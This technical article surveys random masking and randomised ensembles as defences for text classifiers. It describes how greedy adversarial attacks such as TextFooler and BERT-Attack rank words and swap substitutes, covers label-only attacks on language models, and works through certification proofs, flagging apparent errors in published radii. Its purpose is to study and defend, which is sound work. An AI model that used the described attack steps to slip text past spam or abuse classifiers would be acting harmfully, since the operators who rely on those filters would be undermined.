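# Random masking and randomised ensembles as defences for text classifiers

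## Attacks on text classifiers and the idea of averaging over random copies

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Companies use them to catch spam, flag abusive comments, sort news by topic and tell good reviews from bad ones. People have tried to fool classifiers for about as long as they have existed. By 2004, spammers were getting past filters by padding their messages with innocent words. Modern classifiers are far better at ordinary text, since most of them start from a language model trained on a huge body of writing, but deliberate rewording still fools them. In one family of defences, the defender makes many randomly altered copies of each incoming text, classifies every copy, and combines the answers into one.

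### What a classifier returns, and how a rewording changes it

For each text, a classifier computes one raw score, or logit, per class and usually converts these scores into confidence values that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest value. Commercial services often return these values with the label. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) cites the company ParallelDots, whose sentiment service returned a confidence value each for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". Attackers can also use these values to see how each edit changes them.

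An adversarial text reads the same to a person as the original, but the classifier labels it differently. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, illustrate this with the sentence "Season grades for every college football team this fall." The attacker changes "grades" to "scores" and replaces two letters of "football" with digits, giving "fo0tba1l". A reader still sees a sports story. On a slightly shorter version of the sentence, either change alone flipped a sentiment classifier's label from positive to negative. That classifier was built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in hidden words.

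The misspelling works because older classifiers have a fixed dictionary and treat every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. The attacker has in effect deleted the word for the classifier while leaving it legible to people. BERT instead breaks a rare word into fragments, and the fragments of "fo0tba1l" have little to do with football. Deployed products had the same weakness. Li and colleagues altered three words in a film review, and Amazon's sentiment service went from rating it 100% negative to 89% positive.

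### The greedy attack

Most attacks find their edits by greedy search, deciding on one word at a time without revisiting earlier choices. The standard example is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) by Jin, Jin and colleagues.

1. The attacker deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text, and notes how far the score of the correct label falls. For a word w in a text X with correct label Y, the importance of w is F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where F_Y is the classifier's score for Y. (If the deletion already flips the label, the formula adds the rise in the wrong label's score.) This ranking costs one query per word, a query being one call to the classifier.
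2. The attacker takes the most important word, skipping function words such as "the" and "when", and lists up to 50 words close to it in meaning. Candidates with a different part of speech drop out, and so do those that shift the meaning of the whole sentence too far by an automatic measure.
3. The attacker submits the text with each remaining candidate in place. If any of them flips the label, the attack stops and returns the flipped version closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

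On short news items, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier, among the best of 2019, from 94.2% to 12.5%. It used an average of 357 queries per text and changed 22% of the words. On long film reviews, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, using more queries (1,134 on average) but changing only 6.1% of the words.

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan, but ranks words by replacing each one with a mask symbol instead of deleting it. It takes its substitutes from BERT, which predicts words that fit the surrounding sentence. One run of BERT supplies candidates for every position. Because "good" and "bad" fit most sentences equally well, the attack has to use a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks. On the same news items, it reduced accuracy to 10.6% with 213 queries. For each important word, TextBugger tries inserting a space, dropping a letter,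 swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character and substituting a near-synonym, then keeps whichever change lowers the score most.

These attacks do not always preserve meaning. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) show TextFooler changing a film's "easygoing blend of comedy and romance" to "easygoing mixtures of mockery and ballad". They trained a detector to spot such unnatural texts, and success rates fell sharply when the attacks also had to evade it. So part of the attacks' reported success comes from rewordings that a careful reader would find odd.

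### What the attacker can see

TextFooler depends on the scores. An attacker may have more than that to work with, or less.

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how sensitive the score is to each word without trial deletions. TextBugger has a white-box version. A score-based attacker, as in TextFooler and BERT-Attack, sees only the class scores returned for each query. A label-only attacker (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based") sees only the label. The ranking step does not work for this attacker, because deleting one word rarely changes the label and so nearly every word looks equally unimportant.

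Label-only attacks therefore search differently. Many of them start from a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label, then work back towards the original, as Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *PivotAttack*. Their own attack starts from the original and looks for a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. It finds the group by masking other words at random and counting how often the label stays the same, so random masking is useful to attackers too.

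Most experiments on randomised defences used BERT and models of similar size, but newer language models used as classifiers are also vulnerable, at least those that researchers have attacked. Liang and colleagues allowed only 100 queries per text and still found Qwen2.5-1.5B highly vulnerable when it classified without task-specific training; training on the task made it harder to fool. *LBA* (2026) reports successful label-only attacks on three large language models. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) succeed on more texts by running three label-only attacks in sequence, since each works on texts where the others fail.

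*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that among classifiers without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust, although they took more computation to attack. The attacks were GCG and BEAST, which append an optimised string to the text rather than swapping synonyms. Even unoptimised typos can lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors reduced the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by about 9 points, from about 91%. Those were question-answering and reasoning tasks, so the result is only suggestive for classification.

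### The smoothed classifier

Call the ordinary model f, the base classifier. Let T(x) be a random alteration of a text x, which might hide some of its words, swap some for synonyms or delete a few. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over these random alterations:

g(x) = argmax_c P[ f(T(x)) = c ]

Here c runs over the possible labels, P is the probability over the random choices in T, and "argmax" picks the label with the highest probability. *CluCERT* (2025) applies essentially this definition to large language models. The definition works with any model f that returns a label.

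Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so in practice the defender draws a number of random copies, runs f on each, and takes a majority vote. The vote can be reliable even when f is not. For example, if there are two labels and f gives the right one on 70% of the random copies of some text, a single copy gives the wrong label 30% of the time, but a vote over 100 copies is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

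The attacker now needs a rewording such that f gives its random copies some wrong label more often than the right one. It is no longer enough for f to misclassify the rewording itself.

There is a reason to expect that to be harder, which is that adversarial texts tend to be fragile. Wang and colleagues took finished adversarial texts and altered each of them at random in one of four ways: replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms, inserting neutral adverbs, letting a language model replace a single element of the sentence, or translating the text into another language and back. One application undid more than half of the attacks. (They also ran a spelling checker over every text beforehand, which presumably deserves some of the credit where the attack consisted of misspellings.)

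Their explanation is that an adversarial text lies very near the boundary between two labels, just on the wrong side, so a random change may well push it back. The text is likely to be this close because the greedy search stops at the first edit that flips the label. Zeng and colleagues explain the effect in terms of words. An attack often needs several of its edits at once, so if a random mask covers "fo0tba1l", the remaining "scores" may not be enough to mislead the classifier. In their preliminary experiments, masking a few words of an adversarial text tended to restore the correct label. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the ranking of search results.

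The fragility result covers only adversarial texts built against the undefended f and randomised afterwards. An attacker who queries the defended g from the start gets feedback from it at every step, and could in principle keep editing until the text stays misclassified under most random changes. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack, which is harder to defend against, in a separate experiment.

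The method came to text from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise to every pixel, returned the most common answer, and proved how large a deliberate change that answer could withstand. They credit Lecuyer and colleagues with proposing the method as a provable defence. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, instead removed most of the pixels at random to stop attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Masking words is the direct counterpart of removing pixels.

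### Measuring a defence

Papers in this field report four numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test texts that the system labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after a given attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attack changes a correct label to a wrong one. The number of queries is the average number of calls that the attacker makes per text, where each call counts as one query even if the defender classifies many copies to answer it.

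As Chen and colleagues explain, the attack success rate covers only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so a defence can improve its score by misclassifying more clean texts. For example, the success rate against a system with 80% clean accuracy and 40% accuracy under attack is 50%. Against a system with 95% clean accuracy and 45% accuracy under attack, it is higher, at about 53%, even though that system is better on both measures. Accuracy under attack, read alongside clean accuracy, is the safer guide.

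Comparisons between defences used to be close to meaningless, because every paper set its own rules for the attacker and some attacks could rewrite every word of a text. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defences under one set of rules, all with BERT as the base model. The attacker may try at most 50 substitutes per word, because a longer list hardly lowered accuracy further. The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, measured as the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a separate neural network produces for the two texts. The cap on queries is 50 times the number of words in the text, since a greedy search replaces each word at most once, with one of at most 50 candidates. The share of words the attacker may change depends on the dataset.

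| Dataset | Task | Average length | Words the attacker may change | Query cap at average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 44 words | 30%, about 13 words | 2,200 |
| IMDB | Film reviews: positive or negative | 208 words | 10%, about 20 words | 10,400 |
| SST-2 | Short film-review texts: positive or negative | about 20 words | not in the benchmark | not in the benchmark |

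SST-2 appears in many other papers on randomised defences. Chen and colleagues list its average length as 8 words, probably because its training file is mostly phrases cut from longer sentences. Length matters in all these tests because a long review gives the attacker more places to attack. Li and colleagues found classifiers generally easier to break on IMDB than on AG News.

They tested five greedy attacks and kept the three that did the most damage, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and the other three metrics on a random sample of 1,000 texts from it. No defence had access to the attacker's synonym list, which puts methods that train on such a list at a disadvantage. For the randomised defences, they classified 100 copies per query on AG News and 16 on IMDB, and averaged the raw scores over the copies instead of counting votes.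 All three attacks are score-based, and their designers built them for ordinary classifiers, without accounting for answers to the same text that vary between queries.

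## How random masking works

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues first described in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, is the simplest defence in this family. Its random alteration T only hides some of the words. Most later masking methods follow the same outline and change one or two steps.

### The RanMASK procedure

Take a text of h words and a masking rate ρ. RanMASK answers a query as follows.

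1. It works out how many words to keep: k = h − ρh, rounded to a whole number.
2. It picks k of the h positions at random, with every set of k positions equally likely, and replaces each of the other words with BERT's mask symbol. The copy stays as long as the original, and the kept words stay where they were.
3. It runs the base classifier f on the masked copy.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with fresh random choices, then combines the answers by majority vote or score averaging.

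Zeng and colleagues used 100 copies per query when they tested RanMASK against attacks. This is a tiny sample, since a 40-word text with half its words masked has about 138 billion possible copies. RanMASK treats every text the same way because the defender cannot tell which ones an attacker has altered.

Their example starts with the five-word sentence "I really like the movie". The attacker changes the second and fourth words and submits "I truly like this movie". The defender makes five randomly masked copies of the submitted sentence, keeping three words in each. In the table, ■ marks a masked word, and the labels are illustrative.

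| Masked copy | Changed words still visible | Label from f |
|---|---|---|
| I ■ like ■ movie | none | positive |
| I truly ■ this ■ | both | negative |
| ■ truly like ■ movie | "truly" | positive |
| I ■ ■ this movie | "this" | neutral |
| ■ truly like this ■ | both | positive |

Positive wins with three votes out of five. The masks hide words the attacker left unchanged as well as those the attacker changed. The fourth copy is labelled neutral because "like" is masked and nothing else in it expresses an opinion. The last copy gets the right label even though both changed words are still there.

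### Training on masked text

Ordinary training data contains no texts with a third, or even nine tenths, of their words missing. A classifier trained on it would label many of the masked copies poorly, so the vote would be unreliable. Zeng and colleagues therefore train f on masked text. At each training step they take a small batch of labelled texts, mask a share ρ of the words at random, and adjust f to label the masked versions correctly. The drawback is that each masking rate needs its own classifier.

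BERT and similar models suit RanMASK because they learned to predict words hidden by a mask symbol, and RanMASK hides words with the same symbol. They therefore already represent the symbol as a missing word and have some ability to infer what sort of word it was. Zeng and colleagues mostly used RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer on more text. With nine words in ten masked, the smoothed classifier still labelled 91.1% of AG News items correctly.

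Levine and Feizi, who removed pixels from images, had to create their own symbol for a missing pixel. They could not use zero, because zero already means black. So they gave the network two numbers for each pixel, the brightness s and its complement 1 − s, and coded a missing pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness produces. They too trained the base classifier on images with pixels missing.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, applied RanMASK to Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, without training the model further. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 84% on SST-2 and from 85% to 82% on AG News. Accuracy under the TextBugger attack rose by only about 3 points on each dataset, to 48% and 53%, even though the attacker could change no more than a tenth of the words.

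They then had Alpaca fill in the masked words before classifying the completed text. Clean accuracy returned to 90% and 84%, and accuracy under attack rose to 55.5% and 66%, so the problem had been Alpaca's handling of the masks. Filling them in works only when enough text remains to guess the missing words from. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sets the limit at a masking rate of 60% and deletes the mask symbols above that.

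### How often the changed words survive

Suppose the attacker has changed d of the h words. RanMASK chooses among C(h, k) equally likely sets of positions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. A set that keeps all d changed words has k − d places left for the h − d unchanged ones, so there are C(h − d, k − d) such sets. Hence

P(all changed words survive) = C(h − d, k − d) / C(h, k) = [k/h] · [(k − 1)/(h − 1)] · … · [(k − d + 1)/(h − d + 1)]

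The first factor, 1 − ρ, is the chance that a given changed word survives. Each later factor is slightly smaller because each word already kept takes one of the k places. The product is therefore a little below (1 − ρ)^d, and it shrinks quickly as the masking rate or the number of changes grows. In the five-word example, it is 3/5 · 2/4 = 30%. The chance that none of the changed words survives is C(h − d, k) / C(h, k), which is 10% in the example.

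Here are both probabilities for a text of 40 words, about the length of a news item in AG News, with four words changed.

| Masking rate | All four survive | Some but not all survive | None survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.5% | 35.5% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 22.4% | 77.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 89.4% | 5.3% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 77.1% | 22.4% |
| 90% | under 0.01% | 35.5% | 64.5% |

Levine and Feizi explain that their defence relies on copies that contain no changed element. Such a copy is identical to the one the original would have produced with the same positions kept, so f has to give the same answer. When most copies are like this, the attacker can influence only a minority of the votes. Images can be masked heavily enough for this and still be classified accurately. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept just 45 pixels per copy and still labelled about 97%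 of the digits correctly. If an attacker changes eight pixels, about 62% of such copies contain none of them.

Zeng and colleagues explain their defence by the "all four survive" column, and say that they differ from Levine and Feizi on this point. In their account, it is enough that few copies contain every changed word, because a subset of those words often fails to fool f. Masking could then work at rates of 30% or 50%, even though almost every copy would still contain at least one changed word.

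Levine and Feizi's argument is stronger because it relies only on counting and holds for any classifier and any kind of change. Zeng and colleagues' argument depends on how attacks behave. It is plausible for a greedy attack on the undefended classifier, because such an attack makes few unnecessary edits. It is less plausible for an attacker who queries the smoothed classifier and keeps editing until even some of the edits do enough damage without the rest.

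Results on IMDB suggest that an attack can succeed even when masking hides some of its edits. By masking 30% of the words and averaging scores across the masked copies, Zeng and colleagues raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 0.5% to 23.5%, so about three quarters of the attacks still succeeded. TextFooler needs to change roughly 12 words in a 200-word review to fool an undefended BERT, and only about 1% of masked copies would contain all 12. If the attacker needed every edit to survive, hardly any of these attacks could have worked.

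Masking at moderate rates clearly helps, and partial sets of edits presumably do sometimes fail. *RobustMask* offers some further support from search ranking, where it reports that masking cut the success rate of an attack on words and characters from 57.4% to 16.7%. But a proof cannot rely on partial edits being "often not enough to fool the classifier", so RanMASK's certificates, like Levine and Feizi's, start from the share of copies that contain at least one changed word.

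### Masking the words that look out of place

Short texts are hard to defend with random masking. Zeng and colleagues want the probability that all changed words survive to stay below one half, since otherwise most copies contain the complete attack. (Their article prints "greater than 0.5", evidently by mistake.) For SST-2, whose texts average about 20 words, they chose a masking rate of 30%. If the attacker changes two words out of 20, both survive in 48% of the copies, which only just meets the condition. If one change is enough, it survives in 70% of the copies, which does not meet it.

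Masking more words would lower the probability that an attacker's changes stay visible, but it would also make the classifier less accurate. The sentiment of a short text often depends on one or two words. If the only positive word in a text is "love", a masking rate above 50% hides it in most of the copies, so the vote is likely to be wrong even if nobody has altered the text.

Zeng and colleagues changed which words they mask instead of how many. A BERT-based language model estimates each word's probability in context, and RanMASK is more likely to mask the less probable words. The idea is that an attacker's substitute usually fits the sentence worse than the word it replaced, with a misspelling such as "fo0tba1l" being an extreme case.

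They tested the rule on 1,000 SST-2 texts, with RoBERTa as the base classifier and a majority vote. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which scrambles, replaces or deletes letters. The clean accuracies below come from the TextFooler runs.

| System | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack | Under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, undefended | 94.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
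| RanMASK, masks chosen uniformly | 92.7% | 12.9% | 11.4% | 27.5% |
| RanMASK, improbable words masked more often | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 41.7% |

The rule roughly doubled accuracy under the two word-substitution attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points, perhaps because strong opinion words are often surprising ones too. I would have guessed no gain against BERT-Attack, because it picks its substitutes from words that BERT itself considers likely. The gain may have occurred because the attack keeps whichever candidate lowers the score most, which need not be the most likely one.

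On AG News, with nine words in ten masked, the rule made no significant difference. This fits the calculation above, since the changed words almost never all survive masking at that rate. The rule also doesn't choose words uniformly at random, as RanMASK's certificates assume, so its gains on SST-2 are not certified.

A more recent method, *RTD-Guard* (2026), chooses which words to mask instead of masking at random. It masks the few words that a model pretrained to detect replaced words scores as most suspicious, then compares the classifier's confidence before and after. A large shift marks the text as adversarial. This takes two runs of the classifier instead of 100, but it only flags the text and does not correct the label.

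### Sample Shielding: dropping words without retraining

Defenders cannot use RanMASK if they cannot retrain the classifier, for instance because it belongs to another company. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) introduces Sample Shielding, which avoids retraining by leaving words out instead of masking them. The method draws 100 random samples from a text, each with 30% of its words, runs the existing classifier on every sample and takes a majority vote. The samples contain no mask symbols, so the classifier receives ordinary words in shorter, choppier texts.

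The method can also sample whole sentences. With BERT, sampling sentences worked slightly better than sampling words on long film reviews, but it failed on news items, which have too few sentences to choose from. Under the TextFooler attack, accuracy on AG News was 29.6% with sentences and 75.5% with words.

In the main experiment, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews from 91.3% to 1%. Sample Shielding raised it to 74.4% by sampling words and 78.1% by sampling sentences. The attacker had prepared these texts against the undefended classifier and submitted only the finished versions, so the result has the same limit as Wang and colleagues' fragility test.

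Rusert and Srinivasan also tested an attacker who targets the defence itself, using 100 reviews and 30 samples per query. They argue that a website would notice thousands of nearly identical queries, so their attacker practises on a private copy of the defended system. Accuracy under TextFooler is 18% if an attack counts as a success once the private copy returns a wrong label, but 80% if the text must then also fool the real website, which draws fresh samples.

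So most of these attacks ended with a text that the classifier had mislabelled in one vote by chance, rather than one it would mislabel in most votes. The 80% figure is fair for an attacker who stops at the first wrong label and gets one attempt. An attacker who checked each text against several votes before submitting it would presumably do better.

### MaskPure: refilling the masks

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) also leaves the classifier unchanged, but replaces the masks with new words. It makes 11 copies of the text and masks 30% of the words in each. A separate BERT model, tuned on the training texts of the same dataset, fills the gaps, and the ordinary classifier labels the completed copies. The idea comes from image defences that add noise to a picture and then use a generative model to remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes.

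On 1,000 AG News items, MaskPure with score averaging raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 16.5% to 53.5%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 96%. Zeng and colleagues measured 47.3% accuracy under attack and 91.3% clean accuracy for RanMASK with BERT, score averaging and 90% masking. The two teams used different setups, so MaskPure's 6-point lead under attack may not mean much, but one would expect its clean accuracy to be higher because it gives the classifier complete sentences.

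Gietz and Kalita also report 84.0% for a version that returns the winning label with full confidence, however close the vote was. The copies and the classifier are the same as before, but the attacker can learn less from each answer, so the 53.5% is the better measure of what refilling achieves.

Refilling a mask can change the meaning of the text, even when the new word fits the gap perfectly. *CluCERT* criticises earlier methods for letting a large language model fill the masks unchecked. It instead takes substitutes from a synonym dictionary and discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group of copies.

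### RSMI: noise inside the model

The third variant, RSMI, changes the most. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) present this method in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*. It adds normally distributed random noise to the output of a few of the layers between the input words and the class scores, both in training and in use. It also chooses the masks deliberately.

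RSMI chooses which words to mask by calculating how much a small change in each word's internal representation would affect the model's error. It masks the words with the largest effect, on the assumption that an attacker has probably changed such words. This calculation needs access to the model's parameters, so RSMI cannot protect a classifier that the defender can only query.

RSMI predicts in two stages. It first masks the most influential words (four for RoBERTa on IMDB) and takes a vote over five runs, each with fresh noise. If the vote fails a statistical test, RSMI makes 50 new copies of the text, masks a random selection of the influential words in each, and bases its prediction on those copies. When Moon and colleagues ran attacks, they averaged the scores in this second stage, because hiding the scores from the attacker would have made the defence look stronger than it is.

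On 1,000 IMDB reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from 0.5% to 73.4%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 93.0%. The 73.4% is the best of three training runs, which averaged 71.0%. Without masks at prediction time, the same kind of model reached 47.0%, so the noise and the training account for much of the gain and the masks for the rest.

Masks alone did far less. Moon and colleagues compared random masks with chosen ones in a test without noise, hiding between one and five words. Attacks succeeded less often against chosen masks than against a set of 50 randomly masked copies, by 1 to 16 percentage points, but still succeeded on more than 80% of the texts. With four random masks, the attack success rate was 65% for a single copy and 83% for 50 copies. They conclude that the single copy's erratic answers had mostly confused the attack, rather than made the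 model more robust. Five masked words are a small fraction of what RanMASK hides in a long text, so we can't tell from this test how heavier random masking would have performed.

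## What random masking can guarantee

A defence that withstands TextFooler may still fail against another attack. A certificate is a proof, at a stated confidence, that no attack can change a given text's label by altering the text within a stated distance. RanMASK uses Hamming distance, the number of word positions at which two texts of equal length differ. The largest distance for which the proof works is the text's certified radius. If a news item has a certified radius of three, an attacker can replace any three of its words with synonyms, misspellings or nonsense, and the smoothed classifier still returns the same label.

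Levine and Feizi proved this for images with pixels removed, and Zeng and colleagues adapted the proof to text. Earlier certificates for text assumed that the defender knew which synonyms the attacker would choose from. Their certificate doesn't require this knowledge, and it works for any base classifier f.

### Counting the votes within the attacker's reach

Each masked copy again keeps k of the text's h words, so there are C(h, k) possible copies. Let p be the share of these copies to which f gives some label c. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns c.

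Now the attacker changes d words. Pair each copy of the original with the copy of the changed text that keeps the same positions.

1. If the kept positions include none of the changed words, the two copies are identical, so f gives both the same label. There are C(h − d, k) such pairs.
2. If the kept positions include at least one changed word, the copies differ, and f might return any label for the new one.

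The share of pairs that differ is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

The attacker can only take votes from c in these pairs, and only where the original copy had voted for c. Let β be the share of votes for c among the original copies that keep at least one of the changed positions. The attacker can then take at most βΔ from c's vote share, which gives

p′ ≥ p − βΔ

where p′ is c's vote share after the attack. If p − βΔ is above one half, c still has a majority and the label cannot change.

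Levine and Feizi in effect set β to 1. They assume that every copy the attacker can affect had voted for c and that the attacker changes all of those votes. This is always safe because β is a proportion and cannot exceed 1. Zeng and colleagues introduced β hoping to certify more changes with the same votes.

### From a sample of votes to a proof

The defender has to estimate p from a random sample of copies, so the proof has to use a value that p is very unlikely to fall below.

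Zeng and colleagues classify 5,000 random copies and use the Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, to calculate a lower bound on p. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of getting at least as many votes for c as they observed is exactly 5%. If the true p were any lower, that chance would be less than 5%. For n copies with m votes for c, the bound is the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1.

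If 4,500 of the 5,000 copies vote for c, the observed share is 90% and the lower bound is 89.3%. With 90 votes out of 100, the lower bound would be only about 84%. A unanimous vote of 5,000 copies gives a lower bound of 99.94%.

The 95% confidence applies to each text separately. Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 texts per dataset, so up to about 50 of their lower bounds could be too high. Work on images usually allows a 0.1% chance of error, the level that *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) adopts from earlier papers. Using that level here would lower the bounds only slightly. With 4,500 votes out of 5,000, the bound would fall from 89.3% to 88.6%.

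Levine and Feizi point out that the proof is also limited to the exact smoothed classifier, which counts every possible copy, whereas a deployed system takes a vote over a sample. Suppose there are two labels and an attack within the certified radius leaves the right one with 51% of all copies. The proof holds, but a vote over 100 random copies would still return the wrong label about 38% of the time. Following Cohen and colleagues, Levine and Feizi have the system decline to answer when the leading labels are too close to separate. RanMASK's prediction procedure instead always returns the label with the most votes.

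### A worked example: a news item of 43 words

At a masking rate of 90%, each copy of a 43-word news item keeps four words, so there are 123,410 possible copies. The table shows the share of copies that contain a changed word, and the vote share that c needs for a certificate with β = 1.

| Words changed | Copies with a changed word (Δ) | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | over 59.3% |
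| 2 | 17.9% | over 67.9% |
| 3 | 25.9% | over 75.9% |
| 4 | 33.4% | over 83.4% |
| 5 | 40.2% | over 90.2% |
| 6 | 46.5% | over 96.5% |
| 7 | 52.3% | impossible |

Certifying a prediction against changes to five words requires the lower bound to exceed 90.2%, which takes about 4,545 of 5,000 votes. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify it against changes to seven words, because the attacker can then influence more than half of the copies.

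Requiring a majority of all votes is slightly stricter than necessary when there are more than two labels. Levine and Feizi also give a runner-up rule, under which the label c is safe if its share minus Δ exceeds the runner-up's share plus Δ. Suppose that c has 88% of the votes and the other three labels have 4% each. The majority rule certifies four changed words, and the runner-up rule certifies five. However, the runner-up rule requires the defender to estimate several shares at once, which makes each estimate less precise. RanMASK uses the majority rule.

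For longer texts, Δ is close to 1 − (1 − d/h)^k, so it depends on the fraction of words changed and the number of words kept, and hardly at all on the length of the text. To certify changes to a tenth of the words, the defender can keep at most six words per copy, because with seven, more than half of the copies would contain a changed word. The limit is the same for a 60-word news item and a 200-word film review, so f would have to classify each copy of the review from six random words.

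The benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues lets attacks change up to 30% of a news item. RanMASK can certify a prediction against changes that large only if each masked copy keeps a single word. In practice, its certificates therefore cover much smaller changes than the attacks in the usual tests make.

Zeng and colleagues compare RanMASK, which they certified for changes to 5 of 43 words, or 11.6%, with Levine and Feizi's image defence, which was certified for changes to 8 of 784 pixels, or 1%. The fractions differ mainly because the image copies kept 45 pixels and the text copies only four words. Zeng and colleagues credit the difference to their tighter bound, but the same formula gives about the same Δ in both cases, 38% for the pixels and 40% for the words.

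### The certification loop, and a count that is one too high

RanMASK certifies a test text as follows.

1. It classifies 1,000 masked copies and checks that the winning label is the correct one. If not, the text gets no certificate.
2. It classifies 5,000 fresh copies and computes the lower bound on p and an estimate of β.
3. Starting from d = 0, it computes Δ and checks whether the lower bound minus βΔ is above one half. As long as it is, d goes up by one.
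4. When the check fails, it returns d.

The last step contains a mistake, at least as Zeng and colleagues print the procedure. If the check first fails at d changes, the proof covers only d − 1 changes, so the certified radius is d − 1.

The published results of Zeng and colleagues appear to have the same error. At a masking rate of 40%, each word is visible in 60% of the copies, so an attacker who changes one word can influence 60% of the votes. Even if the vote was unanimous, the remaining 40% is not a majority, so no text can get a certificate for one changed word at that rate. Yet they report a median certified radius of one word on AG News at 40% masking, and on SST-2 at 20% masking, where each word is visible in 80% of the copies.

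Zeng and colleagues' main result is that at 90% masking, more than half of the AG News texts withstand any change to five words, though the correct number is presumably four. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, retrained RanMASK on AG News and obtained medians of 2, 4 and 4 words at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, compared with the 3, 5 and 5 that Zeng and colleagues had reported. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference, and their training differed in some details, but it would be explained exactly if the original counts were one too high.

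### The shortcut for β

A more serious problem is that Zeng and colleagues use an average value of β. The value depends on which words the attacker changes, because some words affect the classifier's output more than others. A guarantee has to hold for the worst choice, so it needs the largest β over all sets of d positions.

They arrived at it by experiment. For each text, they drew 200 random sets of positions that an attacker might change. For each set, they drew 10,000 random masks, discarded those that hid every chosen position, and measured the vote share of c among the rest. The average of the 200 shares was almost identical to the overall vote share p, on both datasets and at every masking rate they tried. They therefore set β equal to the observed vote share in all their certificates. Apart from sampling error, the condition becomes p(1 − Δ) > 1/2.

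The close match was guaranteed, because the average of β over random position sets equals p exactly for any text and any classifier. Every copy keeps exactly k words, so every copy overlaps with the same share, Δ, of the possible position sets. On average, copies that vote for c are therefore as common among the copies an attacker can reach as among all copies. The small differences in the experiment were sampling noise. The result therefore gives no information about the worst set of positions.

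A small example, calculated for this reference rather than taken from the papers, shows how the shortcut can certify a text that an attacker can break. A text has ten words and each copy keeps three, which gives 120 possible copies. f returns the correct label on all 36 copies where one decisive word is visible, and on 55 of the 84 where it is hidden. The attacker then replaces the decisive word with one that makes f return the wrong label whenever it is visible.

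| Copies | Number | Correct votes before the attack | Correct votes after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive word visible | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Decisive word hidden | 84 | 55 | 55 |
| All | 120 | 91 | 55 |

Before the attack, the correct label has 91 of 120 votes, or 75.8%. A changed word is visible in 30% of the copies, so the shortcut gives 0.758 × 0.7 = 0.53. This is above one half, so the shortcut certifies the text against one changed word. But changing the decisive word leaves the correct label with 55 of 120 votes, or 46%. If there are only two labels, the wrong one wins by 65 votes to 55.

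With β = 1, the calculation is 0.758 − 0.3 = 0.458, and the text correctly gets no certificate. The vote share after the attack is also 0.458, so the cautious bound is exact in this case. A larger sample would not fix the shortcut, because the error is in the formula, not the estimate of p.

For the other nine words, the shortcut happens to be right if their votes are spread evenly. Changing any one of them would take about 26 votes from the correct label and leave it with about 65 of 120. An attacker who picked a word at random would therefore fail nine times out of ten, but attackers choose words deliberately. TextFooler, for example, first ranks the words by their effect on the score, which is a way to find the positions where β is high.

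The problem also arises in an example that Zeng and colleagues discuss. For a five-word text with two words kept and one changed, they put the required vote share at 83%. There are ten possible copies, so nine votes for c meet that threshold. Each word appears in four copies. If all four copies containing the changed word had voted for c, the change can reduce c's votes from nine to five out of ten, which is a tie.

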